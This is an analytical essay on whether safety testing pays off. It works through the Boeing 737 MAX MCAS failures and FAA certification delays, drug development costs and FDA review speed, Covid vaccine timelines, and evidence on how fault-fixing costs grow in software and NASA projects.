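If an angle sensor failed once in 100,000 flight hours and pilots failed to recover one time in 100, a crash would happen once in 10 million hours, 100 times as often as the rules allow. A fleet of 4,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would have about one such crash a year. If MCAS instead activated only when both sensors agreed, and the sensors failed independently, both would fail in the same hour once in 10 billion hours. The aircraft would then meet the limit even if pilots never recovered.

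When Boeing made MCAS more powerful, it kept the assumption in federal guidelines that a pilot would respond to an MCAS fault within four seconds, despite having evidence against it. According to the House committee, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds and found the result "catastrophic". Boeing was not required to tell the FAA about the test and did not. In 2016, one of Boeing's authorised representatives raised concerns inside the company about faulty sensor readings and repeated activations, which later brought down both aircraft. Colleagues dismissed the concerns or failed to investigate them thoroughly, and the representative did not pass them on to the FAA.

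Boeing also had a commercial reason to make MCAS look unimportant. It wanted pilots of the previous 737 to move to the MAX after a short computer course, without simulator training, and had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if that training proved necessary. In 2013, Boeing staff planned to describe MCAS as part of an older 737 function called speed trim. According to an internal email obtained by the committee, they wanted to avoid tougher certification requirements and effects on pilot training. An authorised representative agreed to the plan.

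The inspector general found that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash, even though Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process. Both organisations considered the aircraft compliant, so the committee took its crashes as evidence that the process itself was flawed.

### Three flights with a faulty sensor

The day before the Indonesian crash, the same aircraft flew to Jakarta with the same faulty sensor, and MCAS began pushing the nose down. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit worked out what was happening and told the crew to cut power to the stabiliser motor. They landed safely, but the captain did not mention the remedy in the maintenance log. The next day's crew fought more than 20 activations before losing control. In the Ethiopian crash, MCAS activated four times during the six-minute flight.

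Crews lost control on two of the three flights, far more often than the one in 100 in the example, and the crew that recovered had an extra pilot to help. Three flights are too few to give a reliable rate, but the results are hard to reconcile with Boeing's assumption that pilots would cope.

Boeing sells aircraft all over the world and has to design for sensors that fail and crews of ordinary ability. Some commentators nevertheless blamed the airlines. Better maintenance might have prevented the first crash, since the FAA later revoked the licence of the Florida firm that had rebuilt the sensor. Pilot inexperience is a weaker explanation, because both captains had flown 737s for more than 5,000 hours.

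### What Boeing hoped to save and what it paid

China, the European Union and Canada grounded the MAX before the FAA did on 13 March 2019. NBC Bay Area reported that the worldwide grounding lasted 20 months. Before the aircraft returned to service, Boeing changed MCAS to compare both sensors and to activate only once per event, and the FAA required the simulator training that Boeing had tried to avoid.

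The promised discount on Southwest's first order of 150 MAX aircraft came to $150 million. In January 2021, Boeing agreed to pay about $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge of conspiring to defraud the FAA over MCAS. The settlement consisted of $1.77 billion for airlines, $500 million for the victims' families and a $244 million fine. Measured against the settlement alone, giving Southwest the discount would have been worthwhile if it cut the chance of the disaster by at least six percentage points.

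The settlement covers only part of the loss. Boeing also had to store finished aircraft it could not deliver and stopped building 737s for several months in 2020. The lives lost were worth far more than the payments to families. Southwest, however, was only one customer. The same discount on a hypothetical 5,000 aircraft would have cost $5 billion, so avoiding simulator training was a serious commercial aim.

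Comparing the two sensors would probably have been much cheaper than accepting the training requirement, because both sensors were already on the aircraft. The main drawback would have been delay. If the redesign and retesting had delayed certification by a month, they would have broken even with a 1-in-20 chance of preventing a 20-month grounding. This holds for any daily cost, provided that the cost is the same before and after the aircraft enters service.

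A day of delay usually costs more after certification, when airlines have already scheduled flights on the aircraft. However, roughly the last eight months of the grounding coincided with the COVID-19 pandemic, when airlines wanted few new aircraft anyway. Counting only the first 12 months of the grounding, the redesign would have needed a one in 12 chance of preventing it to justify the delay.

Some of Boeing's later losses have other causes. In January 2024, a panel blew out of a MAX 9 in flight because workers had not refitted the bolts that held it. The FAA then limited MAX production to 38 aircraft a month and closely supervised the company, according to *Boeing erwartet weitere Verzögerungen bei 777X* (2026), by the German news agency dpa-AFX. The sales lost to that limit resulted from bad manufacturing, not from the missed check on MCAS. Boeing's airliner division also lost $697 million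 in the third quarter of 2026, which the company blamed mainly on its mix of deliveries and the costs of production and supplies, according to Airways' *Boeing Reports US$697m Q3 Commercial Operating Loss as Group Generates Cash*.

### Whether the check only looks cheap in hindsight

The investigators knew which system had failed, so the House committee could search the about 600,000 pages of records it received for warnings about MCAS. An engineer in 2016 had to choose among worries about many systems, most of them harmless. If Boeing had spent an extra month on each of 20 systems, one after another, it would have delayed the MAX by 20 months, as long as the grounding lasted.

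But Boeing had good reasons to single out MCAS at the time. The system was new, engineers had just made it about four times as powerful, and the company already had the simulator result and the representative's concerns. Spending a month on MCAS would have been much easier to justify than spending a month on each of 20 systems. It would help to know how many similar warnings Boeing dismissed without harm. If there were hundreds, the two about MCAS would have been harder to pick out.

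In December 2018, after the first crash, an FAA analysis estimated that the fleet would have about 15 fatal crashes over its lifetime without a fix. Despite this estimate, the FAA kept the MAX flying while Boeing worked on new software, and relied on a notice reminding pilots how to deal with a runaway stabiliser. The Ethiopian crash followed three months after the analysis. HSToday reported that the inspector general found the FAA's response to be in line with its usual process for assessing risk after an accident. The decision to keep the MAX flying therefore seems to reflect a weakness in that process rather than a failure to follow it.

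### Slower approvals for the next aircraft

In December 2020, Congress required manufacturers to disclose more about safety-critical systems and gave the FAA more control over the company employees who act on its behalf. The FAA also accepted all 14 recommendations in the inspector general's audit, although the inspector general doubted that the agency's oversight could reliably spot the next serious problem at Boeing.

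The FAA had particular reason to distrust Boeing's evidence about pilots. The Senate Commerce Committee reported that Boeing had improperly influenced the FAA's own simulator tests while the agency was deciding whether the MAX could fly again. The tests measured how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure, the very assumption that had already proved wrong. A regulator that cannot rely on a company's evidence has to repeat more of the work itself, which takes longer. (California went further with a driverless-car company in 2023 and suspended its permits after an accident.)

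The FAA certified the two remaining versions of the MAX in 2026. It approved the smallest, the MAX 7, in August, according to AFP's *US regulators grant long-awaited Boeing 737 MAX 7 certificate*. It approved the largest, the MAX 10, on 20 October after a five-year wait, according to Werner's (2026) *FAA Finally Certifies Boeing 737 Max 10 For Commercial Delivery*. Airlines should receive the first of each in 2027.

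Testing and final paperwork account for little of the wait for certification. *Boeing 737 MAX 10 secures FAA certification* (Haynes, 2026) reported that the MAX 10 programme included nearly 1,000 flights and more than 2,000 flight hours. That averages little more than an hour a day over five years. Boeing (2026) announced on 28 July that it had finished certification flights for the MAX 7 and MAX 10. The FAA then certified the MAX 7 within a week and the MAX 10 within three months.

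A design fault accounts for part of the remaining delay. The engines' anti-icing system could overheat in dry air and damage the engine housing. The FAA let MAX aircraft already in service keep flying as long as pilots turned the system off within five minutes. Boeing asked for a temporary exemption so that the agency could certify the MAX 7 before engineers had fixed the fault, then withdrew the request in January 2024, a few weeks after the panel blew out. The fault was Boeing's own, but with an exemption, the repair would not have held up certification. Boeing probably withdrew the request partly because few people in Washington trusted the company, or trusted pilots to remember another workaround.

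The causes of delay are harder to separate for the 777X, a much larger airliner that is now seven years late. In October 2025, Boeing moved the first delivery from 2026 to 2027. Chief executive Kelly Ortberg blamed the certification process and said there were no new technical problems, according to FOX 13 Seattle's *Boeing pushes 777X jet deliveries to 2027 amid certification delays* (2025). AVweb's *Boeing Pushes 777X to 2027, Takes $4.9 Billion Charge* attributed the delay more specifically to slow FAA authorisations for test flights. That would fit a loss of trust, but a chief executive also has an obvious reason to blame the regulator rather than the aircraft.

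By September 2026, Ortberg had a different explanation, saying that some tests might slip into 2027 because the engines were not yet certified. dpa-AFX reported that certain engine seals had worn out too quickly and that the manufacturer, GE Aerospace, had begun delivering improved ones in August. Quicker authorisations in 2025 might have saved Boeing little time, since the aircraft would still have had to wait for its engines.

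Boeing (2025) recorded a charge of $4.9 billion when it moved the first delivery to 2027. As an illustration, if lost trust caused even a tenth of that charge, it cost Boeing about $490 million, more than three times the discount on Southwest's first order. A charge of this kind can include costs other than delay.

The delays also cost airlines money. Lufthansa, which is due to receive the first 777X, is keeping some old four-engined A340s until summer 2027 in case the new plane is late again, according to ch-aviation's *Lufthansa keeps A340s longer as B777-9 delays extend to 2Q27*.

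## Safety testing of medicines

Boeing's late aircraft mainly cost money, but a late medicine can also lead to deaths because the patients it would have helped stay ill while they wait. Residents of tower blocks with dangerous cladding are in a similar position. An assessment of safety testing for medicines should therefore count deaths caused by delay as well as deaths that testing prevents.

Drug developers also have fewer ways to respond to a bad test result than engineers, who can add steel to a weak joint. Chemists can rarely fix a molecule that damages the liver, so the company usually abandons it and starts on another. Much of a drug company's spending therefore goes to candidates that never reach the market.

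### From animals to approval

A company first tests a candidate drug on cells and animals to learn which organs it damages and at what dose. In phase 1, doctors give it to a few dozen people, often healthy volunteers, to find a dose they can tolerate. In phase 2, they give it to patients with the disease to get the first real evidence of whether it works and to identify common side effects. In phase 3, they randomly assign more patients to the new drug or to a comparison, such as a placebo, so that any difference in results comes from the drug or from chance. The company then applies to the regulator for approval, which in the United States is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

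Animal tests can miss dangers that appear in the first human volunteers. In London in 2006, six men received an antibody called TGN1412 in a phase 1 trial, at a dose 500 times smaller than one that monkeys had tolerated. All six were in intensive care within a day, and all survived. The trial revealed the danger before phase 2, when hundreds of patients might have received the drug.

The table uses averages from *Costs of Drug Development and Research and Development Intensity in the US* (Sertkaya, Beleche and colleagues, 2024). Costs are in 2018 dollars.

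| Stage | Trials | People per trial | Months | Cost per candidate, $ million | Share that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal and laboratory tests | – | – | 31 | 11.8 | 68% |
| Phase 1 | 2 | 51 | 28 | 7.1 | 60% |
| Phase 2 | 2 | 235 | 34 | 21.0 | 36% |
| Phase 3 | 3 | 630 | 38 | 89.3 | 66% |
| FDA review | – | – | 16 | 2.6 | 88% |

Multiplying the figures in the last column shows that a candidate has about an 8.5% chance of reaching the market. The whole process takes nearly ten years, and it would take more than 12 if companies always finished one stage before starting the next.

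Even phase 3 trials are too small to find rare side effects. Three trials of 630 people each have about 1,890 participants, and perhaps 945 of them take the new drug. If the drug causes liver failure in one patient in 10,000, the chance of seeing at least one case is about 9%. Once a million people take the drug, about 100 will have liver failure. Companies therefore run further studies after approval, known as phase 4, and doctors report suspected side effects.

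### Why estimates of the cost differ

Sertkaya and colleagues estimate that a company spends an average of $172.7 million, including phase 4, on a drug that succeeds. To add the cost of failures, they divide the cost of each stage by the chance that a drug entering it will reach the market. Animal and laboratory tests cost $11.8 million per candidate, but since only 8.5% of candidates succeed, these tests cost about $139 million per approved drug. Including failures at every stage brings the total to $515.8 million.

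The researchers then add the return investors could have earned elsewhere while they waited, at 11% a year above inflation. This raises the total to $879.3 million. Spending on the successful drug makes up about 20% of that total, spending on failed candidates 39% and the cost of waiting 41%.

*Innovation in the pharmaceutical industry* (DiMasi, Grabowski and Hansen, 2016) gives a much higher estimate, based on confidential figures on 106 drugs from ten large companies. *Use of Clinical Trial Characteristics to Estimate Costs of New Drug Development* (Mulcahy, Rennane and colleagues, 2025) instead uses the published accounts of 268 companies to calculate what companies spend for each month a patient is in a trial. It then applies that rate to 38 drugs approved in 2019.

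| Estimate, $ million | Successful drug only | With failures | With failures and cost of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiMasi and colleagues, mean, 2013 dollars | – | 1,395 | 2,558 |
| Sertkaya and colleagues, mean, 2018 dollars | 173 | 516 | 879 |
| Mulcahy and colleagues, mean, 2019 dollars | 369 | – | 1,310 |
| Mulcahy and colleagues, median, 2019 dollars | 150 | – | 708 |

The estimates differ partly because the researchers counted different drugs and costs. Mulcahy and colleagues included trials of a drug for diseases other than the one it was first approved for, whereas Sertkaya and colleagues used FDA records to count the trials behind an application. DiMasi and colleagues relied on companies' reports, which outsiders cannot check.

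A few expensive drugs also pull the mean up. Leaving out two of the 38 drugs cut it from $1.31 billion to $950 million, so the median is a better guide to the cost of a typical drug. The assumed return for investors affects the mean less. Raising that return from 8.1% to 11% would have increased the mean to $1.51 billion.

### How much of the cost is for safety

*Comparing AI Labs and Pharmaceutical Companies*, an essay by a physician, puts safety and quality at 50–90% of drug development costs and argues that AI companies spend far too little by comparison. But that share includes animal studies, all clinical trials, manufacturing standards and failed candidates. Many of the trials mainly test whether a drug works, and many of the candidates failed because they were ineffective.

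A narrow count of safety testing would include only the animal and laboratory tests and phase 1, where safety is the main question. Based on Sertkaya and colleagues' figures, these stages account for 11% of spending on a successful drug, or 38% once failures are included. This count is still imprecise, because companies also use animals to see whether a drug works, and phase 3 produces much of the evidence on side effects.

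The costs of testing a drug's safety and its benefit are hard to separate because the same patients provide data on both. A company that had to prove only safety would still need large trials to find uncommon side effects, and would already be paying for most of what it needs to measure the benefit. The direct cost of the trials that show a drug works can also be modest. *Estimated Costs of Pivotal Trials for Novel Therapeutic Agents* (Moore 2018) put the median at $19 million for 59 drugs approved in 2015 and 2016.

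Late in development, more drugs fail because they don't work well enough than because they are unsafe. *Opportunities and challenges of implementing Pharmacogenomics in cancer drug development* attributes 57% of phase 3 failures to poor effectiveness, 22% to commercial reasons and 17% to safety. But in an analysis of abandoned projects at the drug company AstraZeneca, which also covered earlier stages, safety problems were the reason for more than half. Dangerous drugs tend to fail early, when a company has spent little on them, while it often takes a phase 3 trial to discover that a drug doesn't work.

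### AstraZeneca's earlier rejections

Because failures are expensive, a company can save money by finding them sooner. *Reducing attrition in drug development* (Roberts, Kavanagh and colleagues, 2014) examined AstraZeneca's formal animal safety studies, which are expensive because they must meet regulators' standards. More than 20% of the company's drug candidates had stopped at that stage for safety reasons. Over half of the problems were either sudden effects on the heart and circulation or organ damage that appeared within two weeks of repeated doses. The researchers proposed checking for both in short studies before the formal ones, and expected this to halve the failures.

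Suppose 100 candidates are waiting for formal studies and 20 would fail. If short studies catch 10 of the 20, the company avoids 10 formal studies but pays for 100 short ones. It saves money if a short study costs less than a tenth as much as a formal one. This example illustrates the argument that safety evaluation saves money, which here depends on the early test being cheap.

AstraZeneca also changed how it chose drug candidates. *Lessons learned from the fate of AstraZeneca's drug pipeline* (2014) reviewed the company's projects from 2005 to 2010 and proposed the 5R framework, which tests whether a candidate has the right biological target, tissue, safety, patients and commercial potential. The share of selected candidates that completed phase 3 rose from 4% in 2005–2010 to 19% in 2012–2016. This reduced the number of candidates needed for each one that completed phase 3 from 25 to about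 five.

The company's own staff calculated those figures. The company had also changed many things at once. *Six decades of evidence*, a 2026 paper on why drugs fail, lists new methods of choosing targets, selecting patients, modelling doses and assessing safety. We therefore cannot tell from the figures how much the safety tests contributed. BioCentury's *R is for readout* (2018) reported that the data covered well-established targets and conventional types of drug, which may be easier to develop.

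Luck probably accounts for some of the improvement, because the company reformed its research after an unusually bad period. But Sertkaya and colleagues' pass rates imply that about 10% of candidates typically get from animal tests to the end of phase 3, so a return to that average would explain only about 40% of the rise. The 19% presumably combines the pass rates of different candidates at different stages, because a single group would usually take more than nine years to go through all of them, and the period covers five.

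A higher success rate doesn't necessarily mean more medicines. If a company has 100 candidates and four would succeed, its success rate is 4%. If stricter selection leaves 16 candidates, of which three would succeed, the rate rises to 19%, but patients get one fewer medicine. The company may still be better off, because it can look for new drugs with the money it saves by dropping the other 84 candidates. Whether patients are also better off depends on what the company finds.

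### Fees for faster review

Drug companies in the United States used to wait more than two years for the FDA's decision. By 1992 Congress was worried about the backlog and the patients who could have benefited from the drugs in it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Prescription Drug User Fee Act*. The act let the FDA charge companies for reviewing applications and required it to spend the money on that work. Between 1993 and 2001 the number of staff assigned to reviews rose from about 1,300 to 2,300, according to GAO's *Food And Drug Administration* (2002), by the auditors who work for Congress. (England's building regulator charged fees too, but could not find enough qualified people to hire.)

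Over the same years, the median approval time for standard drugs fell from 27 months to 14. Berndt, Gottschalk and colleagues found in *Assessing Impacts of PDUFA on FDA Drug Approval Times* that much of the fees' effect came in the first five years. A study reported in HBW Insight's *Rx Withdrawals* found that approval times depended on the amount of the FDA's funding, not its source, so taxpayer funding could presumably have shortened them as much.

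The fees were good value for companies. *U.S. Food and Drug Administration*, a review for emergency physicians, reports that the application fee rose from $100,000 in 1993 to $2.37 million in 2016. A return of 11% a year on the $879 million invested in a typical drug is about $265,000 a day. At that rate, the 2016 fee pays for itself if it brings approval forward by nine days, before counting extra sales.

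Approval times for standard drugs fell from 27 months to 14, but patients gained less than this suggests, because standard drugs are those that the FDA does not expect to be much better than existing treatments. The FDA reviews more promising drugs as *priority* drugs, and their median approval time had already reached six months by 1997.

*Analysis of US Food and Drug Administration new drug and biologic approvals* (Seoane-Vazquez, Rodriguez-Monguio and Powers, 2024) reports that the median review took 26.6 months before the fee law and 9.9 months after a further law in 2012. Extra reviewers were only part of the reason, as the share of new drugs with at least one special designation or faster pathway also rose from 49% to 74%. One such pathway lets the FDA approve a drug for a serious disease based on an improvement in a laboratory measurement or other indirect sign, and leaves the company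 to confirm the benefit later. The FDA saves time on this pathway by accepting weaker evidence rather than reviewing the same evidence faster.

Consumer groups feared that faster reviews would let through more dangerous drugs. GAO found that 3.10% of drugs approved in the eight years before the fees were later withdrawn for safety reasons, compared with 3.47% of those approved in the eight years after. Within the second period, the share rose from 1.56% for drugs approved in 1993–96 to 5.34% for those approved in 1997–2000. The FDA objected that there were too few withdrawals to show a real increase.

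The FDA's objection was reasonable. GAO's percentages are consistent with two withdrawals among 128 drugs in the first four years and seven among 131 in the next four. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in six. The withdrawal rate was also lowest in the years when reviews were speeding up most, which doesn't fit a simple explanation that faster reviews led to more withdrawals.

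However, GAO made its comparison too early to include every dangerous drug. The FDA approved the painkiller Vioxx in 1999, and Merck withdrew it in 2004 after a trial linked it to heart attacks and strokes. GAO also found signs of strain at the FDA, where reviewers were getting less training and were leaving at higher rates than scientists at comparable agencies. The figures don't show that the fees made medicines less safe, but they are too sparse to rule it out.

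### Covid vaccines

In 2020 Covid-19 vaccine makers compressed a process that usually takes many years into less than one. Pfizer and its partner BioNTech began human trials in April and started their main trial, which combined phases 2 and 3, on 27 July. They applied to the FDA for emergency use authorisation on 20 November and received it three weeks later.

The companies saved much of the time by overlapping steps. They tested several versions of the vaccine in small groups and moved the best one into the large trial without the usual gap for analysis and new funding. Moderna ran some of its animal experiments at the same time as its first human trial. Both companies also manufactured doses before they knew whether their vaccines worked.

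Developers of Covid-19 vaccines still ran large randomised trials. Pfizer's had about 44,000 participants, half of whom received a placebo. By November 2020, 162 people in the placebo group and eight in the vaccinated group had developed Covid. The FDA also required at least two months of safety data after the final dose for half of the participants. When a participant in AstraZeneca's vaccine trial fell seriously ill in September 2020, the company stopped giving doses, and the American part of the trial did not resume for almost seven weeks.

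The vaccine makers had some advantages that other drug developers lack. The virus was spreading so fast that enough participants caught it within months, and researchers had worked for years on related coronaviruses and on mRNA, the technology in both vaccines. The FDA also authorised the vaccines before anyone knew how long protection would last. Very rare side effects emerged only later, because a trial of 44,000 people was too small to detect them reliably. In April 2021, the United States paused Johnson & Johnson's vaccine after six women among about 6.8 million recipients developed unusual blood clots.

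Governments carried much of the financial risk. The US government paid about $955 million towards Moderna's development costs and ordered doses in advance. Pfizer paid for its own development, although its partner BioNTech had a German government grant. Pfizer would receive $1.95 billion for its first 100 million American doses only if the FDA authorised the vaccine. Some other investments failed, including Merck's two vaccines, which the company abandoned in January 2021 after disappointing early trials.

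An invented example shows why companies rarely build factories for ordinary drugs before knowing whether the drugs work. A factory costs $500 million, the product has a one in four chance of working, and building early would bring it to market 180 days sooner. If the product works, the company needed the factory anyway, so the expected waste is three-quarters of $500 million, or $375 million. The expected gain is a quarter of 180 days, or 45 days. Building early breaks even only if each day gained is worth $8.3 million, about 30 times the $265,000 a day in investment returns on a typical drug. Some best-selling drugs do earn $8.3 million a day. In late 2020, when about 2,000 Americans were dying of Covid every day, getting vaccines a day sooner was worth far more than that to the public.

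Running phase 2 and phase 3 trials at the same time also exposes more patients to drugs that don't work, because phase 2 normally screens those drugs out before phase 3 begins. Nearly two drugs fail phase 2 for each one that passes, so if every company overlapped the trials, about 3,400 people would join phase 3 trials of failed drugs for each drug that passed phase 2.

### The patients who wait

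The AIDS drug AZT provides some of the strongest evidence that withholding a drug during testing can lead to deaths. In a 1986 trial, 19 of the 137 patients taking a placebo died, compared with one of the 145 taking AZT. The organisers stopped the trial early and offered everyone the drug. At those rates, about 130 more of every 1,000 similarly ill patients would have died without AZT over the few months of the trial. The drug's benefit proved temporary because the virus became resistant, but many of these patients had no other treatment.

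If a heart drug would save 5,000 lives a year, delaying it by 13 months results in about 5,400 deaths that it would have prevented. High testing costs can also stop companies from developing a medicine, especially one for a rare disease with few customers. Congress has offered tax credits and exclusive sales rights for rare-disease drugs since 1983.

Olson (2002), in *How Have User Fees Affected FDA*, wrote that scholars had blamed the FDA's slow reviews partly on excessive caution, because the agency feared approving a drug that later caused a tragedy. In an earlier tragedy, in 1937, about 100 Americans died after a company sold an antibiotic dissolved in a poisonous liquid without testing it for safety. *Food and drug administration's critical path initiative and innovations in drug development* describes how Congress responded with a 1938 law that required companies to show a new drug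 was safe before selling it.

That law gave Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer, the power to hold back the sleeping pill thalidomide in 1960. She kept asking the company for more evidence, at first because of reports of nerve damage. Meanwhile, doctors abroad discovered that the drug caused severe birth defects, and it harmed thousands of babies in western Europe. The delay protected most American families, partly because people in other countries were already taking the drug, so it would not have worked if every regulator had waited.

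Pfizer's cholesterol drug torcetrapib raised the "good" form of cholesterol, as the company had hoped, and a regulator that relied on that measurement might have approved it. But in a phase 3 trial of about 15,000 people, 82 of those taking it had died by December 2006, compared with 51 of those not taking it. Pfizer stopped the trial and abandoned the drug. If a million similar patients had taken it for as long, about 4,000 more of them would have died.

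The case against delay gets stronger as a drug moves through testing. Only about one in eight drugs that enter phase 1 reaches the market, so patients who could buy any of them would mostly get drugs that don't work or do harm. By the time a company applies for approval, the drug has an 88% chance of reaching the market. While an application sits in a queue, patients wait and no one learns more about the drug, so hiring reviewers was a much safer way to save time than dropping a trial would have been.

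A formula for setting the approval threshold can count a death from a bad drug and a death from waiting equally, but regulators have reasons to give more weight to deaths that can be traced to their decisions. Suppose a disease kills 10,000 people a year and an unapproved drug would save 2,000 of them. Without the drug, all 10,000 die, and nobody can tell which 2,000 would have lived. If the drug is approved and causes liver failure in 50 patients, their doctors can identify the cause, their families can sue, and Congress can ask who approved it. President Kennedy gave Frances Kelsey of the FDA a medal for keeping thalidomide off the US market, but an official who approves a good drug a year early cannot identify the people it saved.

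The victims of a bad approval are easy to identify only when the harm is unusual, as it was with thalidomide. If torcetrapib had been approved, its victims would have been almost as hard to identify as patients harmed by a delayed approval. Everyone in its trial was already at high risk of heart disease, so a doctor treating one of the 82 patients who died could not have known whether the drug was responsible.

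## Finding faults early in software and spacecraft

AstraZeneca's researchers hoped to save money by rejecting unsafe drug candidates before the company had spent much on them. Software engineers claim more broadly that almost any fault costs more to fix the longer it stays in a system. They usually say the cost rises a hundredfold between writing the requirements, which describe what the system must do, and running the finished product. If that is right, early safety evaluation pays for itself nearly everywhere.

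A fault can take more work to fix if it is found later. For example, the designers of a hospital's records system may not know that some patients have two surnames. If they learn this while writing requirements, they only have to add a sentence. Once programmers have built the system, they have to change the database, the forms and the tests. After release, someone also has to correct thousands of patients' records.

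### Where the hundredfold figure comes from

The American software engineer Barry Boehm published early figures on the cost of fixing software faults in 1976, and a famous curve in his 1981 textbook *Software Engineering Economics*. The curve used data from large projects at IBM, Bell Labs and two other companies. It showed that a fix cost more the later it was made, with the cost rising about a hundredfold on large projects even before delivery, and much less on small ones.

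Boehm later qualified the claim. In *Software Defect Reduction Top 10 List*, Boehm and Basili (2001) said that fixing a problem after delivery is "often" 100 times more expensive than fixing it during requirements and design, but that the ratio is closer to five for small, noncritical systems. They added that good architecture reduces the ratio even in large critical systems, because most fixes then stay inside one small module. Steve McConnell (2001) cited data from Hughes Aircraft in which a requirements fault took ten times as much effort to correct during system testing as during requirements analysis.

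NASA's *Error Cost Escalation Through the Project Life Cycle* (Stecklein, Dabney and colleagues, 2004) estimated how much more a requirements error costs to fix at each later stage of a project such as a large spacecraft or a military aircraft. It used three methods: adding up costs from the bottom, breaking down total costs, and working through a hypothetical project. It estimated that an error costing 1 unit to fix at the requirements stage costs 21 to 78 units during integration and testing, and between 29 and more than 1,500 once the system is in operation. The estimates for the operational stage vary about 50-fold, so they give a project manager little help in deciding how much to spend on reviews.

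The evidence for these curves is weaker than their fame suggests. According to TechWell's *What Does It Really Cost to Fix a Software Defect* (2013), Laurent Bossavit checked the studies that Boehm cited and concluded that Boehm had misrepresented them, and that one had found a two-to-one ratio in the opposite direction. Stecklein and colleagues cited nine sets of earlier figures to support their own. According to Menzies, Nichols and colleagues in *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve* (2016), only Boehm's set came from actual project costs, and four of the others were fictitious examples.

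Part of the rise can also come from dividing the fixed cost of testing among fewer faults. Jones (2021), in *Software Quality Metrics*, gives an example in which every repair takes five hours and costs about $379, and every round of testing costs $2,000 to prepare and run. An early round that finds 20 faults costs $479 per fault. The final round finds only one fault, at a cost of $2,379, almost five times as much, even though the repair takes no longer.

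### The study of 171 projects

Menzies and colleagues tested the claim on 171 software projects that ran between 2006 and 2014 at 45 organisations, including banks and makers of medical devices. Developers recorded when they made each fault, when they removed it and how many minutes the work took. The researchers divided the time spent on each review or test by the number of faults it found. Jones warns about this method, which tends to overstate the time late fixes take, so it should have favoured the traditional claim.

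They found almost no sign of it. The median requirements error took 13 minutes to find and fix in a requirements review, 10 in the programmers' own tests, 33 in integration testing (when developers combine their parts) and 24 in system testing. The table compares the two studies' multiples for requirements errors.

| Stage when engineers find the error | Stecklein and colleagues | Menzies and colleagues |
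|---|---|---|
| Requirements | 1 | 1 |
| Design | 3–8 | 0.7–0.8 |
| Coding or building | 7–16 | 0.8–1.0 |
| Integration and system testing | 21–78 | 1.8–2.5 |
| Operation | 29 to over 1,500 | – |

The median time to fix faults in design and code rose even less, by at most 60%. Medians could hide a few faults that took very long to fix, but even the slowest tenth of requirements errors took only three times as long to fix in system testing as in review.

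The researchers reported that nearly all the differences were statistically insignificant, but this doesn't rule out an increase. Repair times varied so much that a 2.5-fold rise would be hard to detect, though it would matter to anyone paying for the work. A rise of 20-fold or more would have been hard to miss.

The projects were also very different from a spacecraft. The median project had six people and lasted 61 days. Among projects that recorded their size, the median was about 4,200 lines of code. All 171 used the Team Software Process, a method in which developers review their own work and then each other's, and they removed 44% of faults before coding began. Two of the four authors worked for the institute that developed the method. A team that reviews everything early may have few deeply buried faults left to find, so the study can't show what happens to teams that skip early reviews.

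The largest gap in the study by Menzies and colleagues is that its data stop at delivery. Toshiba and IBM told researchers at an earlier series of workshops that fixes after delivery on large projects cost 137 and 117 times as much as early ones, respectively, but neither company provided the underlying data. Menzies and colleagues also did not separate serious faults from trivial ones, and about a quarter of the fixes were changes to documentation. NASA's Johnson Space Center had found a similarly flat pattern for some noncritical faults, which took 1.2 hours each early in a project and 1.5 hours late.

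### Which faults become expensive

Whether a review is worth its price depends heavily on how much more the faults would cost to fix later. Suppose a requirements review costs $100,000, and each fault it finds costs $1,000 to fix at that stage. If later tests would find the same faults, and each would then cost 21 times as much to fix, the review pays for itself by finding five. If each would cost 2.5 times as much, the review has to find 67.

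The traditional claim fits best when other people have built on the faulty decision, or when the repair involves more than editing code. Changing a satellite's power supply after assembly may mean taking the satellite apart and repeating its vibration tests. Boeing's change to MCAS was mostly a software update, but regulators had already grounded the aircraft and had to approve it again. By contrast, correcting one line on a shopping website may take ten minutes at any stage of the project.

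Modern tools have made many late fixes cheaper. When Boehm published the first figures, programmers still used punched cards, and today a company can update a website several times a day. A developer who can release fixes that quickly can sensibly leave some faults for users to find. This would be reckless where one failure can kill someone, because the fix would come after the harm.

### Early study and NASA's cost overruns

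NASA's experience seems to support early work of a broader kind. Its projects begin with Phase A, in which a team decides whether a mission is feasible, and Phase B, in which it settles the basic design and budget. Detailed design, construction and testing follow. In 1992 Werner Gruhl of NASA's Comptroller's office compared spending on the two early phases with later overruns for 32 programmes from the 1970s and 1980s. Honour (2004), in *Understanding the Value of Systems Engineering*, reproduces the data. If D is spending on the early phases, T the target for the remaining cost and A what the remaining work actually cost, the comparison is between

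early share = D ÷ (T + D)

overrun = (A − T) ÷ (T + D)

Most programmes had an early share below 10% and an overrun well above 40%. Those with larger early shares overran less, and the trend line accounted for about 52% of the variation. Judging by this line, the best early share was about 15%. Honour cautions that Phases A and B include much more than systems engineering, the work of making the parts of a system function together. They also include much more than safety evaluation.

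People at NASA have made similar claims for decades. *The Importance of Cost Considerations in the Systems Engineering Process*, by Hodge, describes a study by Don Hearth, a NASA centre director, which found that the most successful uncrewed programmes spent 5–10% of their total cost in Phase B. *The critical role of advanced technology investments*, by Mankins, recalls a finding from the mid-1980s that every project that spent less than 5–10% of its eventual budget on early studies and technology overran by at least 40%. Mankins was arguing for a larger technology budget at the time.

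These two claims measure early study as a share of final cost, which makes projects that overran appear to have studied less. If two projects each spend $50 million on early study, that is 10% of the final cost for one that finishes at $500 million, but 5% for one that finishes at $1,000 million. Gruhl avoided this problem by dividing by the target cost. An unrealistically low target would raise both the early share and the overrun, which would work against the pattern in Gruhl's data, where larger early shares go with smaller overruns.

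The correlation still may not be causal. A manager who insists on a long study is probably also careful with contractors, and a project rushed to meet a political deadline may skimp on study and overrun because of the rush. A study can also reduce the measured overrun without saving money if the overrun is measured against an estimate made after the study. In a hypothetical case, a mission will cost $600 million, but NASA first estimates $400 million. A $30 million study finds half of the missing cost, and NASA raises its estimate to $500 million. The overrun on the remaining work falls from 50% to 20%, but the spacecraft costs the same to build and the total bill rises by $30 million.

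This helps explain why later research disagreed with Gruhl. The National Research Council's *Controlling Cost Growth of NASA Earth and Space Science Missions* (2010) reviewed studies of more recent missions that found little or no correlation between the share spent in Phase B and cost growth. Those studies took their baseline at the start of Phase B, so increases in the estimate during the phase counted as growth. A better estimate still lets NASA simplify or cancel a mission before signing the main contracts, though this is a smaller benefit than the one Mankins describes.

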